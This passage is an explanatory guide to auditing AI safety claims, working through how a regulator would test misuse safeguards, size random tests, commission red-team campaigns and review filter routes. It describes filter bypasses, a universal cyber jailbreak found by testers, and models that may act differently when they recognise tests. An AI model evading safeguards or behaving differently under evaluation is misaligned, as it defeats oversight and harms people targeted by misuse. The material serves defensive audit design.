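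A legal requirement may encourage companies to do only the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that this may make it harder for auditors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are only for show. Both could be right, depending on whether the law requires the company to produce a particular document or the auditor to answer a particular question.

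Some people would prefer a public body. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed measure that would create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state entity with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. The commission would not need to attract clients, but it would have to compete with these companies for staff.

### From test results to full review

The table lists the arrangements roughly from the shallowest check to the deepest. The order is a judgement, because most of the arrangements are new and some let the auditor decide how deep to go. None involves checking the entire design.

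| Arrangement | Status in November 2026 | Who checks | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | Voluntary | Government testers | Run their own tests, with whatever access the developer grants |
| SB 53 | In force | State officials | Read the developer's framework and summaries of its assessments |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Process audit or tests |
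| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, not yet fully in effect | Registered or designated private auditors | Mainly process audit; deeper if the company agrees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Independent auditors | Probably process audit, once a year |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | Voluntary | METR | Examine the developer's written argument and evidence |
| California's November proposals | Not law | Licensed private auditors, reporting to the state | Tests and verification at every stage, with "sufficient access" |
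| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission or its experts | Documents first, then tests, with a right to request source code |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Agreements signed | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Tests, and a sample of the code, data, records and model internals |
| Assurance levels 3 and 4 | Not yet feasible | Private auditors | Review of the whole organisation, with little taken on trust |

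## A worked plan for checking one AI safety claim

A reviewer of an AI safety case has to turn its claims into a list of tests to run and material to read. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help breaking into other people's computers get past its model's safeguards. The safeguards are refusal training, a filter that reads every request and answer, and a system for banning accounts.

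The plan below takes its structure from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). The paper starts with the claim that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk, then divides that claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that somebody can check.

Their main claim is about harm, so they also have to estimate how many people attempt an attack, how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do. Suppose 100 people try each year, and 1% succeed without the assistant, 3% with an unprotected assistant and 1.2% with a protected one. The safeguards then cut the number of successes the assistant adds from two a year to one every five years. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

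The 1 in 1,000 claim doesn't depend on any of these estimates, but it is also less informative. A red team is a group hired to try to get past safeguards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anybody could have used it.

### Step 1: split the claim into parts

The regulator first has to decide what counts as one request. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so nobody can work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In this plan, every message counts as a request, including a second attempt at the same question. A request gets past the safeguards if the answer is at least half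 as useful as an unprotected model's.

The claim also has to name the product it covers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major deployment configuration, because a developer may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers. This claim covers only the version for the general public.

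| Part of the claim | Test or review | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble what users send | Review | Experts compare them with real traffic |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these requests succeeds | Test | Randomly drawn requests |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Both | Realistic tests; comparison with live records |
| Skilled attackers do not push the rate above the limit | Test | Red-team campaigns |
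| Every route to the model passes through the safeguards | Both | System design and logs; a trial on each route |
| The released version is the tested one | Review | Version records |
| The developer repairs new weaknesses in time | Both | Incident records; a drill |

For the third part, Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to refuse in tests and then help attackers in use, because it would need to have a goal that helping them would serve. That is a good reason to worry less here than in a test for sabotage. But models have become better at recognising tests since 2025, so the regulator should still ask for realistic tests.

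### Step 2: size the tests

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 test requests without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740. The tester has to choose between these plans before testing starts, and the shorter one rejects many systems that meet the claim.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
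|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

The regulator here chooses the middle row. If a person takes five minutes to grade each answer, the grading takes about 400 hours.

Real traffic is probably the best source of requests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it write a new last reply to conversations that users had held with an earlier model (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). A regulator could ask for the same test using only conversations that a classifier had labelled as harmful. But this would leave out harmful requests that the classifier missed, which may be the most likely to succeed, so experts should also read a random sample of unlabelled traffic.

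Near-copies reduce the value of the tests. If each request appears in *m* wordings, and ρ measures how similar the results for those wordings are, the number of tests needed grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten wordings and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the plan would need about 9,000 tests instead of 4,740. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

Even if the claim is true, there may be a lot of misuse. If users send a million such requests a year, just under 1,000 can succeed without exceeding the limit.

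### What a red team adds

The calculation assumes that tests are random draws from future requests, but attackers change their next message after a refusal and share methods that work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that attackers who adapted to a broad set of recent defences got past them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' failure rate in fixed tests had been near zero.

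Attackers are more likely to succeed if they simply keep trying. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid testers tried to make a small model with an output monitor break its instructions. They succeeded in 0.2% of attempts but on 7.1% of tasks, because they made about 43 attempts per task. At this claim's limit of 1 in 1,000, someone who made 43 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 4% of the time, and someone who learned from each refusal would probably do better.

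A method that gets past the safeguards on every request is a bigger problem. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, and that it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. If 1% of a million requests used such a method, 10,000 would succeed, ten times what the claim allows. Random tests drawn from last year's traffic would not detect it.

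The regulator therefore commissions ten red-team campaigns of 80 hours, each run by different people who do not share results. Clymer and colleagues would hire people for their skill at getting past safeguards, pay them well for success, and give them at least the resources and information a real attacker would have. They would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, because they might gain from a clean result.

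Ten failed campaigns would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 26% of similar campaigns would succeed. Kaur explains that each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the last answer. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 campaigns succeeds would take 2,995 campaigns without a success, or about 133 years of work for one person. The red team therefore can't establish the number in the claim, but it can find a serious weakness, and the time it needs is a rough measure of the effort needed to defeat the safeguards.

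A failed campaign is also little evidence that a system is strong unless the team could have beaten a weak one. Kaur suggests measuring the team's skill on a reference model known to be weak. Suppose a team gets past 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the team instead gets past 85% of strong systems, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

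### Step 3: choose what to review

The reviewers first list every route to the model, including the chat service, the API, other companies' platforms and older versions still in use. They then compare the number of answers the model gave on one day with the number of decisions the filter recorded, and any difference needs an explanation.

A route that carries few requests can still make the claim false. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, so 8.5% get past the model itself. Suppose 2% of the million requests arrive through a partner's platform that has no filter, and the model refuses requests there at the same rate. About 1,700 would succeed, even if the filter stopped everything elsewhere. Ordinary requests are probably easier to refuse than those in OpenAI's tests, so the real number could be much lower.

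OpenAI's filter for GPT-5.5 works in two stages. A fast program identifies conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then determines whether to block the answer. For a design like this, the reviewers should ask how often the first stage misses relevant conversations, because those conversations never reach the second stage.

The reviewers also need to know who can switch the filter off. To support their claim that safeguards will stay in place, Clymer and colleagues rely on the developer's written policies and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them. This leaves out the developer's own staff, who may loosen a filter because customers complain about it. The reviewers should check the list of people with permission, the record of every change, and the alarm that sounds when the filter stops. GovAI wants developers to report how often safeguards block harmless requests.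 A high rate is a sign that somebody will soon want to loosen the safeguards.

The developer must keep the test requests away from the people who build the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would also withhold the process for generating them, since a team that knows the process can train for the test without seeing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for one set of tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Reviewers can compare the two halves. If the model does much better against the attacker it trained on, it has probably learned to handle that attacker's patterns rather than to be cautious in general.

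The last item is whether the tested version is the released one. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the AI Security Institute got past them, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented the institute from checking the final one. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external campaigns. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the institute's experts would have failed against the final version. In this plan, the regulator would wait for them to try again.

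Reviewers can compare versions with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. Reviewers need separate hashes for the model, the filter and the settings.

### Step 4: follow an unannounced slice

The regulator picks the slice after the developer has submitted its safety case. It draws one of the 4,740 tests at random, say number 3,108, and asks for its records the same day, so nobody has time to tidy them.

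An auditor starts with the 1 in 1,000 claim and finds the test report behind it, then the entry for test 3,108. The auditor checks where the request came from, which versions of the model and filter received it, what the filter decided, what the model wrote and who graded the answer. The auditor then grades the answer without seeing the original grade, and sends the same request to the released system. A wrong grade or a crashed test counted as a refusal would matter.

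One trace could easily miss a fault like this. If 5% of the records are faulty, the auditor has to trace 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The regulator should also trace a weakness that the red team reported, from the first report to the repair and the retest.

### Step 5: decide what reopens the checks

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which deals with groups of AI agents, recommends recertifying a system after any change to its resources, model, prompt or rules. It also recommends repeating the procedure for a new deployment instead of reusing the old numbers. A regulator could save some effort by matching the check to the change.

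| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All |
| New filter, or a looser setting | Random tests, red team, version check |
| New route, such as a partner's platform | Route review, and random tests on that route |
| Customers may now train the model further | All, on a model that a tester has trained further |
| Looser access for vetted users | A separate claim for that group |
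| Outsiders publish a new method of attack | Red team, and all earlier attacks |
| Users begin to send different requests | Review of the test requests, then random tests |

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists further training and new outside methods among the events that call for fresh tests.

Frequent updates make this harder. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and filters every 24 hours to close newly found weaknesses, so strictly, each test result would be valid for only a day. A practical compromise is to rerun all known attacks after each update, along with 300 fresh random requests. Over ten days, the 3,000 random tests measure the average of ten versions rather than the latest one, but each day's 300 have a 95% chance of exposing an update that lets 1 request in 100 through.

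The regulator must also set a deadline for repairs. Clymer and colleagues allow one month, which they call arbitrary. In their simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards collapse, because an attacker needs a long time to cause large-scale harm. But a month is too long for a claim about individual requests. If 5% of a million yearly requests used a method that always worked, about 137 would succeed each day, using up the year's allowance in just over a week.

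Before any test begins, the regulator writes down which findings would lead it to refuse approval:

- more than one success in the 4,740 random tests
- a public route that bypasses the filter
- test requests in the training data
- a released version that differs from the tested one, unless the developer can show that the difference is harmless
- a red-team method that works on most requests, and still works after the repair
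- missing records for the slice

The developer can correct most of these and apply again, but it has to repeat the affected tests from the beginning.

### Signs of a check badly done

The most obvious sign is that the developer alone chose the tests. When the AI Security Institute got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, it didn't matter that OpenAI had supplied the requests, because a failure reveals a weakness whoever chose them. A pass on the same requests would have been much weaker evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* accept a third party that only assesses the developer's evidence, but that reviewer should at least add some requests of its own.

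Another sign is that the reviewers read documents without seeing the system. A policy may require two people to approve switching off the filter, but the log may show that one engineer switched it off alone on five nights.

The worst sign is that no finding could have changed the decision to release the model. This is likely if the developer announced the release date before the tests began, or if the reviewers' report was due after the launch. Anyone judging a finished check can ask the reviewers what they would have done if ten test requests had got through. If they would only have mentioned it in the report, the developer was going to release the model anyway.
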